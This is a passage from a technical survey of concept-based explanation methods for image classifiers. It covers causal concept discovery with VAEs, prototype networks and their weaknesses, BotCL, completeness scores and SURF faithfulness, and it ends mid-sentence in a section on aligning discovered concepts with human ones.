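Tran, Akimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation*, want explanations that mention parts: a letter is an E because it has a bottom stroke and a middle stroke but no right stroke. Their VAE has three kinds of latent variable. A binary switch $\gamma_i$ determines whether concept $i$ is present. A variant $v_i$ describes the form it takes, such as the length of a stroke. Global variants $\beta$ describe properties of the whole letter,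 such as its slant. The decoder receives $\beta$ and, for each concept, the product

$$\psi_i = \gamma_i\, v_i .$$

When a switch is off, its product with the variant is zero, so the variant has no effect. A variant close to zero would make "on" and "off" look nearly the same, so Tran and colleagues use a distribution in which every variant is at least 0.5. This substantially increased the switches' effect on the classifier.

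Training minimises a loss with three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{VAE}} + \lambda_R L_R - \lambda_C\, I(\gamma; Y).$$

The first part of the loss is the negative ELBO, with adjustable weights on its KL terms. The second, the interpretability regulariser, compares each reconstructed image with a copy in which one switch is reversed. It penalises changes to many pixels. It also penalises a switch that darkens some pixels and brightens others, because turning a concept on should only add to the letter. The third part rewards information flow from the switches to the classifier's output.

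The method found a bottom, a middle and a right stroke when it was applied with three switches to a classifier for the handwritten letters A to F. Removing the bottom stroke from an E changes the classifier's output to F, removing the middle stroke changes it to C, and adding a right stroke changes it to B. The variants captured the lengths of the bottom and middle strokes and the shape of the right one.

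To summarise many such changes, Tran and colleagues compute the share of images in class $u$ that move to class $v$ when someone sets switch $i$ to $d$:

$$w_{u,v}^{do(\gamma_i = d)} = \frac{1}{|X_u|} \sum_{x \in X_u} \mathbb{1}\big[f(\hat{x}^{\,do(\gamma_i = d)}) = v\big].$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $\hat{x}$ is the VAE's reconstruction of image $x$, and $X_u$ contains the images whose reconstructions the classifier assigns to $u$. They draw these shares as a transition graph with the letters as nodes. Solid arrows stand for turning a concept on, dashed arrows for turning it off, and thicker arrows for larger shares. The graph omits shares below 0.1. It shows that the classifier uses the bottom stroke to tell E from F and B from A.

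### Concepts that occur together

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues draw all latent factors independently. Tran and colleagues object that useful concepts are usually correlated, because they depend on the class. Each letter from A to F has its own combination of the three strokes, which leaves two of the eight possible combinations unused, those with neither a bottom nor a middle stroke. If each stroke were included independently with probability one half, a quarter of the generated images would have one of these two combinations. The classifier would still assign these images to letters, so the estimated influence would partly describe shapes absent from the data.

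They therefore estimate the joint distribution of the switches from the encoder's output:

$$p^*(\gamma) \approx \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \prod_{i=1}^{M} q(\gamma_i \mid x).$$

The encoder treats the switches as independent within each image, but averaging over images preserves their correlations. If half the images clearly had two strokes and the other half clearly had neither, the average would give almost no weight to having only one. Training repeats the estimate at every step as the encoder changes.

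Information flow still equals mutual information under this prior, because the proof only needs the switches as a group to be independent of the variants, and the switches may depend on one another. However, $I(\gamma; Y)$ measures only the influence of the whole group, so Tran and colleagues need the transition graph to show how much each switch contributes. The ELBO keeps its independent prior for the switches, so the estimated correlations enter only the causal term.

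Computing this term requires a sum over every setting of the switches, and the method generates and classifies multiple images for each setting. Three switches have $2^3 = 8$ settings, but 20 have more than a million, and the 112 attributes of CUB would have far too many to sum over. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues avoid the full sum by sampling, which gives a noisier estimate.

### Removing parts of the loss

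Tran and colleagues trained ten models with the estimated prior, ten with the VAE's own independent prior and ten without the causal term. They compared the mutual information with a more direct measure, the total transition effect, which adds up the shares $w_{u,v}$ over all pairs of classes and averages over the concepts. (The published formula includes transitions from a class to itself. These would make the total the same for every model, so the sum must leave them out.)

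Without the causal term, the models learned no switches with a substantial effect. The VAE alone does not seem to encourage separate switches for the strokes. With the independent prior, the estimated mutual information was high in some runs even though the switches changed few predictions. With the estimated prior, the two measures agreed better, which supports the objection to assuming independence.

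Without the regulariser, the method found concepts that changed the output but explained little. On a classifier for the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, one switch turned every 4, 7 and 9 into a 1. This causal effect is large, but it does not help a user understand why an image counts as a 1. With the regulariser, the method found a top stroke that distinguishes 7 from 1.

The user's knowledge therefore enters the method through the rules about pixels. Tran and colleagues present this as an advantage, since users can supply their own rules. They designed the rule about adding and removing pixels for grey-scale images, where the parts of a letter differ from the background in brightness. The same rule would discourage a concept that switches wings between red and brown, because changing a colour can raise some pixel values and lower others. The regulariser doesn't specify any concept, but it favours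 adding or removing strokes over most other ways of changing a letter.

It also made the concepts more consistent from run to run. To measure this, the researchers compared the transition graphs of the best four runs out of ten, to exclude runs in which the optimisation had failed. The comparison therefore does not show what a user would get from a single run. Tran and colleagues warn that users might keep training until a set of concepts they like appears by accident.

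They also trained a model like that of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues on the six letters, with three causal factors and seven others. The most influential factor changed the bottom, middle and right strokes at once. Lowering it turned one D into a B and another into a C. This mixing is expected because rotating the causal factors does not change the objective.

### What these interventions establish

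Setting $\gamma_i$ to zero and running the decoder and the classifier is an intervention on a system of two programs. The experimenter sets $\gamma_i$ directly, so no hidden common cause can influence both $\gamma_i$ and the output, as one could in an observational medical study. The result is therefore a causal fact about the decoder and the classifier together.

It is less certain that the concept a person sees causes the classifier's prediction. As with StylEx, a control can change fine pixel patterns along with the visible stroke. It can also combine concepts that usually appear together. Tran and colleagues want to avoid concepts like the sky, which appears in most pictures of planes but may not cause the prediction "plane". But if nearly every plane in the data is in the sky, a generator can use one control for both. Changing it will then change the output whether the classifier depends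 on the wings or the sky. To separate them, the generator would have to draw planes without sky, which the term for realistic images discourages when such pictures are rare.

These methods do not establish what causes what in the world. This is easy to miss in the letter example because a letter is made of its strokes, so adding a right stroke to an E produces a B for a human reader too. In medical images such as Koh and colleagues' knee x-rays, a concept can change the diagnosis without causing the disease.

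### Concepts that cause other concepts

Claims about links among the concepts themselves need different evidence, since nobody can set a dog's breed and watch its eyes change. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models*, ask when unlabelled images determine such links. In their model, an image is

$$x = g(d, c),$$

where the discrete concepts $d$ include things like the kind of eyes or fur, and the continuous variables $c$ describe size, lighting and angle. Some kinds of eyes and fur occur together because of a higher-level concept, the breed, which affects the image only through them. There can be further levels above it.

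The model uses neither labels nor an auxiliary variable, so it must rely largely on the concepts being discrete to identify them. For example, the four combinations of values of two binary concepts form the corners of a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives each coordinate three possible values, so the rotated coordinates cannot be binary concepts.

It does not exclude every re-mixing. Let $d_1$ be the kind of eyes and $d_2$ the kind of ears, and replace $d_2$ by a variable $e$ that is 1 when $d_1$ and $d_2$ differ. Both variables in the new pair are binary, and together they contain the same information. However, drawing the ears now requires both $d_1$ and $e$, so $d_1$ affects eyes and ears while $e$ affects only ears. Kong and colleagues rule this out by requiring that no concept's affected image parts lie entirely within those of another. Their other main conditions for the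 concepts in $d$ are:

- Every combination of concept values has a positive probability, and different values of a concept's causes give it different distributions.
- No two latent variables have the same neighbours in the graph, and none can be split into two.
- The image determines $d$ and $c$. For fixed $d$, it changes continuously with $c$, and $c$ changes continuously with the image.

They state that, under these conditions, the images determine each concept up to the names of its values, and also which parts of the image it affects. In the proof, the images for each setting of $d$ form a connected sheet. Each image determines its $d$, so it belongs to exactly one sheet.

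The sheets must also stay apart, and the stated conditions do not ensure this if $c$ can grow without limit. For $x = d + c/(1 + c)$ with $c \geq 0$, the images for $d = 0$ fill the interval from 0 up to 1, and those for $d = 1$ continue from 1 up to 2, with no gap in the data between them. Restricting $c$ to a bounded range keeps the sheets apart. In practice, plumage that shades gradually from pale to dark gives no discrete concept, even if people divide it into "pale" and "dark".

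The condition on combinations is also hard to meet. The letters A to F violate it if the strokes are the concepts, because two of the eight combinations of strokes never occur. A breed that always has long fur also violates it, because it never occurs with short fur.

### Finding the levels above

Once the low-level concepts are known, the method looks for hidden causes of their dependence. Take two groups of features, $A$ and $B$, with two binary features each. Their joint probabilities form a table with four rows and four columns. If a breed with two values explains all the dependence between the groups,

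$$P(A, B) = \sum_{b=1}^{2} p(b)\, P(A \mid b)\, P(B \mid b).$$

Each breed contributes one column of probabilities times one row, so the table is a sum of two such products. A table's non-negative rank is the smallest number of such products, all without negative entries, that add up to the table. Kong and colleagues prove that this rank equals the number of states in the smallest set of variables that separates the two groups in the graph. So if the rank is 2 when it could be 4, there is a hidden variable with two values. Finding the non-negative rank can take a lot of computation, but ordinary rank tests worked well enough in the experiments.

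The theorem for the whole hierarchy needs more conditions. Independence between variables must come from the graph, not coincidence. Each hidden concept must have enough children and other neighbours, and none may belong to a group of three that are all directly linked. Even then, the data determine the graph only up to merging some redundant concepts and reversing some arrows, because statistics can show that two concepts are linked without showing which is the cause.

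The method's F1 scores on nine simulated hierarchies were between 0.93 and 0.98. F1 combines the share of recovered links that are correct with the share of correct links recovered. An earlier method scored between 0.63 and 0.69, but it was not designed to find higher-level concepts. The simulated data came from mixtures of normal distributions, which are much simpler than photographs.

For real images, Kong and colleagues use diffusion models. They suggest that noise destroys fine details first and that heavy noise leaves only high-level concepts, so different noise levels correspond to different levels of the hierarchy. In one test, they added words to the prompt partway through generation. "Dog" had an effect only when present from the start, whereas "wide eyes" still worked when added at step 5, so they concluded that "dog" is the higher concept. Changing "a dog" to "a big dog" clearly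 changed the eyes but not the tree's branches, which they interpreted as a causal link from "dog" to "eyes".

This test starts from six named concepts (dog, tree, eyes, ears, branch and leaf), so it does not discover them. A dog also covers more of the picture than its eyes, so the same order would appear if the model settled large regions first, much as position emerged before rotation in Burgess and colleagues' VAE tests. A big dog has big eyes because the eyes are part of it, which does not make them an effect of the dog. In another experiment, the researchers edited the model's internal representation along directions found without labels. Early edits changed breed, species or gender, and later ones changed details such as a collar or the pattern of a shirt. These results also fit their interpretation, but they state that their theorems do not guarantee that diffusion models recover the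 hierarchy.

### Causal graphs with and without labelled factors

CausalVAE, a model from 2021, learns links between concepts by adding a structural causal model to the latent variables of a VAE. In its linear form, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise:

$$z = \Phi^{\top} z + \epsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z = (I - \Phi^{\top})^{-1} \epsilon .$$

For birds, the matrix $\Phi$ might encode arrows from sex to colour and from sex to size. Setting sex would then change both, while setting colour would change neither sex nor size. CausalVAE needs labels for the generative factors, which tie each latent variable to a factor that people have already named, so it learns how these concepts are related but does not discover them.

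The same is largely true of the model in Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), *Structural Causality-based Generalizable Concept Discovery Models*. They argue that generative factors stay the same for a data set while useful concepts depend on the task. For example, deciding whether a picture shows a heart on the left requires a concept that combines shape with horizontal position, while detecting a heart in the top half requires one that combines shape with vertical position. Their graph is bipartite, with arrows running only from independent factors $z$ to concepts $c$. Each concept is a non-linear function of weighted factors plus noise, and a weighted sum of the concepts predicts the task label.

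Training uses both task labels and labels for the generative factors. In a data set of simple shapes, the factor labels record whether the object is a heart and where it is, so they are concept annotations. The method discovers only which factors to combine. On these shapes, it identified 93% of the relevant factors for tasks that depend on two factors and 88% for tasks that depend on three. The researchers defined each task as a conjunction of conditions on the factors, so comparing the factor labels directly with the task labels could also reveal the relevant factors. Giving classification more weight raised accuracy but made the learned factors match the true ones less closely.

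*Concept-free Causal Disentanglement with Variational Graph Auto-Encoder* (Feng, Zhang and Yang, 2023) does without the factor labels; "concept-free" means free of concept labels. Its data are networks, such as web pages and the links between them. An encoder computes independent noise variables for every node, and a causal layer turns them into factors $G$ using the same kind of equation as CausalVAE. The probability of a link between nodes $i$ and $j$ is $\sigma(G_i \cdot G_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The method learns $\Phi$ from the network alone, with a penalty that keeps the arrows from forming a loop.

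The links cannot determine these arrows. Suppose the first factor affects the second with strength 1 and does not affect the third. Rotating the second and third factors by 45 degrees gives a model in which the first affects both with strength 0.71. The noise variables are still independent and normal, and all products $G_i \cdot G_j$ are the same, so both graphs predict the same links. The model also reconstructs the nodes' attributes, but this does not determine the arrows either, because a flexible decoder can undo the rotation.

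Feng and colleagues argue that the factors converge to the true concepts given enough data, and that concepts found this way are better than human-labelled ones. However, more data would not help to choose between the two graphs in this example, and the researchers did not compare the factors with human-defined concepts.

The main test is how well the model predicts missing links, measured by ROC-AUC. The model scored highest on five of six networks, but on three of those its lead over the best earlier model was only 0.01 or 0.02. On the sixth, Cora, it scored 0.85 against 0.93 for the best competitor. The reported gain of up to 29 percentage points is over the weakest competitor on one network, where the gain over the strongest is 15 points. Removing the causal structure lowered the score by 0.01 to 0.13. This suggests that dependent factors fit the networks better than independent ones,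 but not that the model learned the correct causal directions.

The table compares the supervision that these methods need.

| Method | Where the causal links run | Labels and other human input |
|---|---|---|
| O'Shaughnessy and colleagues | From concepts to the classifier's output | The classifier's outputs, no concept labels |
| Tran and colleagues | From concepts to the classifier's output | The classifier's outputs and rules about how a concept may change the pixels |
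| Kong and colleagues | From higher to lower concepts, and from these to the image | None in the theory, named concepts in the prompts of the diffusion test |
| CausalVAE | Among concepts | Labels for the generative factors |
| Sinha and colleagues | From generative factors to concepts | Labels for the factors and the task |
| Feng and colleagues | Among concepts | None beyond the network and its nodes' attributes |

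## Interpretability requirements as training terms and scores

Tran and colleagues made their concepts easier to understand with a rule about pixels that suits letters but little else. Other researchers have stated more general requirements, for example that concepts should be few, distinct and sufficient for the prediction, and turned them into training terms or scores. PACE and LCBM also came with lists of such requirements.

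### Concepts multiplied by relevances

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from linear regression, where the formula is its own explanation: every input has a fixed weight, and the prediction is the sum of the weighted inputs. They replace the inputs with learned concepts and let the weights depend on the image:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x).$$

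One network computes the concept values $h_i(x)$ and another computes the relevances $\theta_i(x)$. If a photograph scores 0.9 for "hooked beak" and 0.5 for "dark wings", and their relevances for "hawk" are 2 and $-1$, the hawk score is $1.8 - 0.5 = 1.3$.

This form guarantees little by itself. If a concept had the value 1 in every image, its relevance could be the output of any network at all. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge this, and therefore require the relevances to be stable. Near any image $x_0$, they may change only as far as the concepts do:

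$$\lVert \theta(x) - \theta(x_0) \rVert \leq L\, \lVert h(x) - h(x_0) \rVert$$

for some constant $L$. This condition is hard to enforce directly, so training uses a substitute. If the relevances were constants, the chain rule would give $\nabla_x f = \theta^{\top} J_h$, where $J_h$ holds the derivatives of the concept values with respect to the pixels. The stability penalty is the difference between the two sides:

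$$L_\theta = \lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\top} J_h(x) \rVert .$$

By the product rule, the difference equals $\sum_i h_i(x) \nabla \theta_i(x)$, the part of the output's change that comes from changing relevances. For the concept that is always 1, this is the whole change in the output, so a strong penalty would stop the network from telling images apart by varying that concept's relevance. The penalty thus pushes the network to put information about the class into the concept values.

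The penalty is weaker than the requirement it replaces. Suppose the background of a photograph changes gradually while both concepts, beak and wings, keep the value 1, and their relevances move steadily from 2 and 0 to 0 and 2. The changes in relevance cancel, so the output stays at 2 and the penalty is zero, even though the explanation has switched from the beak to the wings.

The concepts themselves should meet three requirements:

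- Fidelity means that the concepts preserve the relevant information in the image. A decoder reconstructs the image $\hat{x}$ from the concept values, and training penalises the error.
- Diversity means that a few non-overlapping concepts are enough to describe each image. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola encourage this through sparsity.
- Grounding means that people understand the concepts immediately. It has no training term. Users simply see the training images with the highest values for each concept.

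The complete loss is

$$L_y\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda L_\theta + \xi L_h(x, \hat{x}),$$

where $L_y$ is the classification error and $L_h$ the reconstruction error. It has no separate term for sparsity, although the appendix calls $\xi$ the sparsity strength. More importantly, nothing in it makes the images with the highest values for a concept have something recognisable in common.

The constraints reduced accuracy only slightly on handwritten digits, from 99.1% without the stability penalty to 98.7% with the strongest one tested. The model's relevances also changed much less under small changes to the input than the scores from common post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP. One of the digit concepts seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, and another for a stylised 2. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, accuracy was 78.6%, and dominant colours and patterns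 characterised the concepts. When the model classified a deer as a ship, its explanation suggested that the blue background had caused the error. Such explanations can be useful, but concepts like "blue" and "striped" are of limited help in distinguishing a deer from a horse.

### Prototypes from the training images

A prototype network builds grounding into the model by tying each concept to a piece of a real photograph. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced the best-known version, ProtoPNet. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, and the model compares each vector $z$ with each learned prototype $p$:

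$$s(z, p) = \log \frac{\lVert z - p \rVert + 1}{\lVert z - p \rVert + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a very small number. A distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.69, and a distance of 0.02 gives about 3.9. The highest similarity anywhere on the grid is the prototype's score, and the last layer predicts the class from these scores.

Every prototype belongs to a class. Near the end of training, the method moves each one to the closest feature vector from a training image of its class, so it can show the prototype as a patch of that image. It explains a prediction by pairing patches of the new photograph with similar prototype patches, such as one from a training photograph of a hawk. *This Looks Like That* reports that the patches closest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses or the yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers.

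Such pairs explain a prediction only if the same patches are similar to both the network and the user, and for the same reasons. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi et al., 2021) tested both directions of this assumption on ProtoPNets trained on CUB.

To find patches that the network scores as similar but people do not, the researchers changed pixels by at most 8/255 of their range, which people do not notice. They chose the changes to move a prototype's best match elsewhere in the image. After such a change, one network matched its prototype of a bird's head to the belly in a new photograph instead of the head, with a higher similarity than before, and still named the right species. In a test on 200 images, the researchers could move the best match of at least one of the five strongest prototypes in 99.5% of images for one network and in 93.0% for another.

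For the opposite direction, the researchers compressed the images of half the species as low-quality JPEG files before training, a change people hardly see. The networks identified 80% to 82% of the test birds when the same species were compressed as in training, but only 45% to 50% in the original photographs. The networks had evidently learned to rely on traces of the compression. The explanations did not reveal this, because they still showed pairs of bird patches with high similarities. These similarities dropped sharply when the researchers removed the compression.

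The compression result seems more worrying than the altered pixels because it can occur without anyone attacking the network. It can happen whenever images of different classes come from different sources, as x-rays from several hospitals might. Like a saliency map, a pair of patches also does not show which property of the region mattered.

Hoffmann and colleagues tried two repairs. The first, training on deliberately altered images, reduced the success rate of their pixel changes to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 76% to 56% and from 80% to 59%. The second addressed compression by compressing training images at random, regardless of species. Accuracy on the original photographs was then 76% to 78%, and the similarities became less erratic, though some of the problem remained. The second repair is easy to apply, but only after one suspects the right artefact.

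### BotCL: attention, consistency and distinctiveness

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, return to the self-explaining network and change both its structure and its training terms. In their model, BotCL, each concept $k$ has a learned vector. An attention mechanism compares this vector with the features at every location $m$ of the image and outputs weights $a_{km}$, which are all close to zero if the concept is absent. The concept's value is

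$$t_k = \tanh\Big(\sum_m a_{km}\Big).$$

A total attention of 0.1 gives a value of 0.10, and a total of 2 gives 0.96. A linear classifier, $\hat{y} = Wt$, predicts the class from these values alone. Its weights are the same for every image, so the model cannot bypass its concepts by varying the weights, as a self-explaining network can.

Four terms accompany the classification error:

- The consistency term rewards similar features in the regions where different images show the same concept.
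- The distinctiveness term penalises similarity between the average features of different concepts.
- A third term pushes every concept value towards 0 or 1.
- The last one is a choice between a reconstruction loss, as in the self-explaining network, and a contrastive loss.

Reconstruction suits handwritten digits, whose strokes are nearly always in the same places. A list of concepts that are present or absent cannot say where things are in a natural photograph, so Wang and colleagues use the contrastive loss there. They rescale the values to $\hat{t} = 2t - 1$, so that a present concept counts as 1 and an absent one as $-1$, and treat

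$$\sigma(\hat{t} \cdot \hat{t}\,')$$

as the probability that two images belong to the same class, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With three concepts, two images that agree on all of them get a probability of 0.95. One disagreement lowers it to 0.73, and disagreement on all three to 0.05.

This loss needs the class labels, and it assumes that images of one class show the same concepts. Male and female red-winged blackbirds, for example, belong to one class but show different concepts. The loss also pushes apart the concept values for two gull species that share most of their visible features. Like the majority vote over the CUB attributes, it favours concept values that describe the species rather than the individual photograph.

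The table gives the accuracies that Wang and colleagues report. The baseline is an ordinary network. The artificial images contain up to 15 shapes, five of which determine the classes.

| Model | CUB | ImageNet, 200 classes | Handwritten digits | Artificial shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.1% | 78.6% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Self-explaining network | 64.2% | 67.3% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| ProtoPNet | 72.5% | 75.2% | 98.1% | 99.2% |
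| BotCL with reconstruction | 69.3% | 72.0% | 98.3% | 78.5% |
| BotCL with contrastive loss | 74.0% | 79.5% | 98.0% | 99.8% |

With only 50 concepts, BotCL slightly outperformed the baseline on both collections of photographs. It stayed competitive up to about 200 classes but not beyond. Training also tended to fail when the number of concepts was too large, so users have to tune this number for each data set.

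Some of the concepts look sensible. One represented the yellow head of the yellow-headed blackbird. When the researchers switched it off and searched for the images with the most similar concept values, the results included more birds with black heads. Switching off a concept for feet changed nothing, since most birds in the photographs have visible feet. In images of digits, one concept seemed to respond to a missing stroke that would have closed a circle. Participants in a user study could describe most of the concepts they saw.

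Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a method has found the kind of concepts researchers want. On the artificial shapes, k-means with 15 clusters gave an accuracy of only 74.7%, but its concepts had a purity of 0.98, a score that is high when each concept covers a single shape. BotCL's purity was 0.74, because a single concept often covered several shapes. Changing the weights of the consistency and distinctiveness terms hardly affected accuracy on the photographs. Wang and colleagues conclude that different sets of concepts may classify equally well, which leaves researchers free to add terms for the kind they want.

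### How much of the prediction the concepts recover

In a bottleneck model, the accuracy already measures how well the concepts suffice for the prediction. A post-hoc method has no classifier that runs on its concepts alone, so Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, construct one. They measure how strongly each part of an image matches each concept vector and set weak matches to zero. A small trained network $g$ then maps these concept scores back to activations, and the original network's remaining layers classify the result. Let $A_c$ be the best accuracy that any $g$ can achieve in this way, $A_f$ the network's own accuracy and $A_r$ the accuracy of guessing. The completeness score is

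$$\eta = \frac{A_c - A_r}{A_f - A_r}.$$

If the network is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 10% of the time and the concepts allow 74%, then

$$\eta = \frac{0.74 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = \frac{0.64}{0.80} = 0.80 .$$

Yeh and colleagues also use completeness to find the concepts. They train the concept vectors and $g$ together to maximize the probability of the correct class. A second training term pulls each vector towards the image parts closest to it, so that these parts resemble one another, and a third keeps the vectors apart.

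A complete set can contain concepts of very different importance. Suppose that the score of 0.80 belongs to two concepts, and that the first scores 0.5 alone and the second 0.4. These add up to 0.9, more than the pair achieves, because some of the information is in both. ConceptSHAP divides the total using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what a concept adds over all orders in which one could introduce the concepts. For $m$ concepts in a set $C$, the share of concept $i$ is

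$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{(m - |S| - 1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\, \big[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\big].$$

With two concepts, there are only two orders. The first concept adds 0.5 when it comes first, and $0.80 - 0.4 = 0.4$ when it comes second. The second concept adds 0.4 or $0.80 - 0.5 = 0.3$. The shares are therefore

$$s_1 = \frac{0.5 + 0.4}{2} = 0.45, \qquad s_2 = \frac{0.4 + 0.3}{2} = 0.35,$$

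and they add up to 0.80. The Shapley value is the only division that always adds up to the total, treats interchangeable concepts equally, gives nothing to a concept that never adds anything, and respects weighted sums of scores. It also handles the classifier that answers "species A" for dark wings or a hooked beak but not both. Each concept scores 0 alone and the pair scores 1, so each gets 0.5.

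Interchangeable concepts get equal shares, so if a concept with a share of 0.8 appears twice in the list, each copy gets 0.4. An important property can therefore look minor because the method has found it several times. For this reason, Yeh and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the 70 concepts they extracted for a classifier of 50 animal species, leaving 53. Computing the exact shares of 53 concepts would require measuring the completeness of about nine quadrillion subsets, so in practice one has to estimate the shares.

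On artificial images like those in the BotCL experiment, users who looked at the best-matching image parts identified all five relevant shapes from these concepts. They found just under four on average with k-means or PCA, and three with ACE. For a classifier of film reviews, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. Their published shares of this score add up to only 0.90, perhaps because the shares are estimates. Two of the concepts contained mostly negative phrases and two mostly positive ones. Adding phrases from the most negative concept to the reviews lowered the average predicted score from 0.52 to 0.10, so the classifier responds to them.

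High completeness is easier to reach than it may seem. Each part of an image has its own concept scores, so with ten concepts on a seven-by-seven grid, $g$ can use 490 numbers. Completeness is also based on correct answers, not agreement with the network. If the network and the reconstruction are each right 90% of the time, completeness is 1, even if they disagree on a fifth of all images.

### Faithfulness with a simpler calculation

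*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) makes a broader objection about the surrogate, the calculation that turns an explanation into a prediction so that its faithfulness can be checked. Kumar and Ahuja argue that this calculation should resemble how a reader gets from the listed concepts to the output. In their experiments, the surrogate behind the completeness score was a network with about a million trained parameters. Users see a short list of concepts with importances, but the score also depends on this network, which they never see.

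They are equally critical of tests that delete concepts, which ACE, MCD and CRAFT rely on. It is unclear when a concept has been completely removed with everything else left intact. Greyed-out images or altered activations may also be unlike any that occurred in training, in which case the network's response to them can be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), copies the form of a classifier's last layer, with concept values in place of activations. The score for class $i$ is

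$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, c_{ik}(a),$$

where $c_{ik}(a)$ is the value of concept $k$ for the embedding $a$, and $\alpha_{ik}$ is the importance that the method assigned to it for class $i$. Nothing in this sum needs training. One error measure is the average difference between $\hat{y}_i$ and the network's class scores. Another converts both into probabilities and computes

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - \hat{p}_i| .$$

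If the network assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three classes and the surrogate assigns 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is 0.2. The maximum error is 1.

Kumar and Ahuja compared the measures by scoring three explanations whose ranking they already knew. The best used the weights of the network's last layer as concepts and importances, the second had random importances, and the worst had random concepts as well. With SURF, the errors in the probabilities were 0, 0.86 and 0.88, respectively. The surrogate that ICE uses rebuilds the embedding from the concepts without using the importances, so it gave a perfect score even to the explanation with random importances.

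The completeness surrogate agreed with the network on 9% of images for the best explanation and on 98% for the worst. The 9% looks like a training failure, since the definition assumes the best possible $g$ and the concept values here are just rescaled class scores. The 98% is more serious. Random directions can retain enough of the embedding for a trained network to recover the class, so the high completeness score is correct, but it does not make those directions an explanation.

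The table compares seven discovery methods on a classifier of everyday objects, with five concepts per class. The last column is the share of images for which the surrogate and the network chose the same class.

| Method | Error in the probabilities | Same class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.20 | 99.2% |
| MCD with segments from SAM | 0.38 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.43 | 99.4% |
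| ICE | 0.63 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.88 | 90.6% |
| Completeness-based concepts (Yeh and colleagues) | 0.88 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO, based on singular value decomposition | 0.93 | 0.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. They attribute this partly to most methods learning a class's concepts only from images of that class. The surrogate then has to apply the concepts for "hawk" to pictures of chairs, where their responses may be arbitrary. Using more concepts hardly helped CRAFT, ICE, CDISCO or the completeness-based method, while both versions of MCD improved steadily before levelling off. On other tasks, a sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed by 3.7 years on average from a network that estimates people's ages, and MCD's surrogate agreed with a classifier of facial attributes 96.6% of the time.

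The verdict depends on reading the importances as coefficients. CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices, which cannot be negative, so there is no reason to expect a sum weighted by them to equal a class score. Part of CRAFT's error therefore reflects a mismatch between its importances and the formula. Kumar and Ahuja could reply that an explanation is incomplete if it does not show users how to get from the concepts to the output, which seems fair. Still, for ICE and MCD the surrogate nearly always picked the right class, which may be all some users need. SURF also applies only to a network's last layer, whereas many concepts come from earlier ones.

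### Good scores for concepts nobody understands

SURF gives a perfect score to an explanation with one concept per class, where each concept is the direction the network uses to recognise that class. This explanation is complete, and it is as sparse as possible because each answer needs only one concept. But it explains the answer "hawk" by the concept "hawk", so Kumar and Ahuja recommend reporting SURF together with a separate assessment of interpretability.

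Concepts can also score well without meaning anything to people. For example, the 200 species of CUB can be numbered in binary with eight digits, and each digit treated as a concept that is present if the digit is 1 for the species the network predicts. These eight concepts are few and distinct, and together they determine the prediction, so their completeness is 1. Even a linear classifier can recover every species from them. But no one would see what the birds whose third digit is 1 have in common. BotCL's consistency term would discourage such concepts, because the birds that share one would also differ in the network's features. However, this term relies on similarity as computed by the network, which Hoffmann and colleagues showed can be far from the similarity people see.

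Yeh and colleagues suggest that if completeness is high but the concepts make no sense, the network may be using concepts that are hard to explain to people. Alternatively, the method may have mixed understandable concepts into ones that are not, for example by rotating colour and size by 45 degrees. The completeness score would be the same in both cases.

We can only tell whether an explanation works by having someone use it. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues point out that existing measures often assess only the set of concepts and neglect how well an explanation communicates them. They score explanations by how well an automated simulator makes predictions using them. This is much cheaper than recruiting participants, but a simulator might succeed with concepts that a person would not understand.

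## What it means for a discovered concept to match a human one

People name a discovered concept after looking at examples of it, then use the name to predict how the network will treat other images. The prediction can fail even if the name fits every example they saw. For instance, a variable they call "size" may also change with a bird's position in the picture. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) defines the conditions under which the name of a person's concept keeps its meaning when applied to a network's concept, and calls this relation alignment.

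### Two observers and their vocabularies

In this account, a person and a network observe the same image, and each describes it with a separate set of variables. The person's variables have names and differ from one person to another. For example, a doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients. The person's variables also don't have to be the generative factors. Most people judge whether an apple is ripe by its redness, without knowing the biological processes that ripened it.

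Imagine that the person has a knob for each of her concepts and a display of the network's variables. She turns the knob for size, the bird in the image grows, and she watches the display. If one variable responds to this knob and to no other, and always rises as the bird grows, she can safely call it "size". Formally, each discovered concept $m_j$ must have the form

$$m_j = \mu_j\big(h_{\pi(j)},\, n_j\big),$$

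where $h_{\pi(j)}$ is its counterpart among the human concepts and $n_j$ is independent noise. Two conditions apply:

- As long as the counterpart stays fixed, $m_j$ does not respond to changes in anything else.
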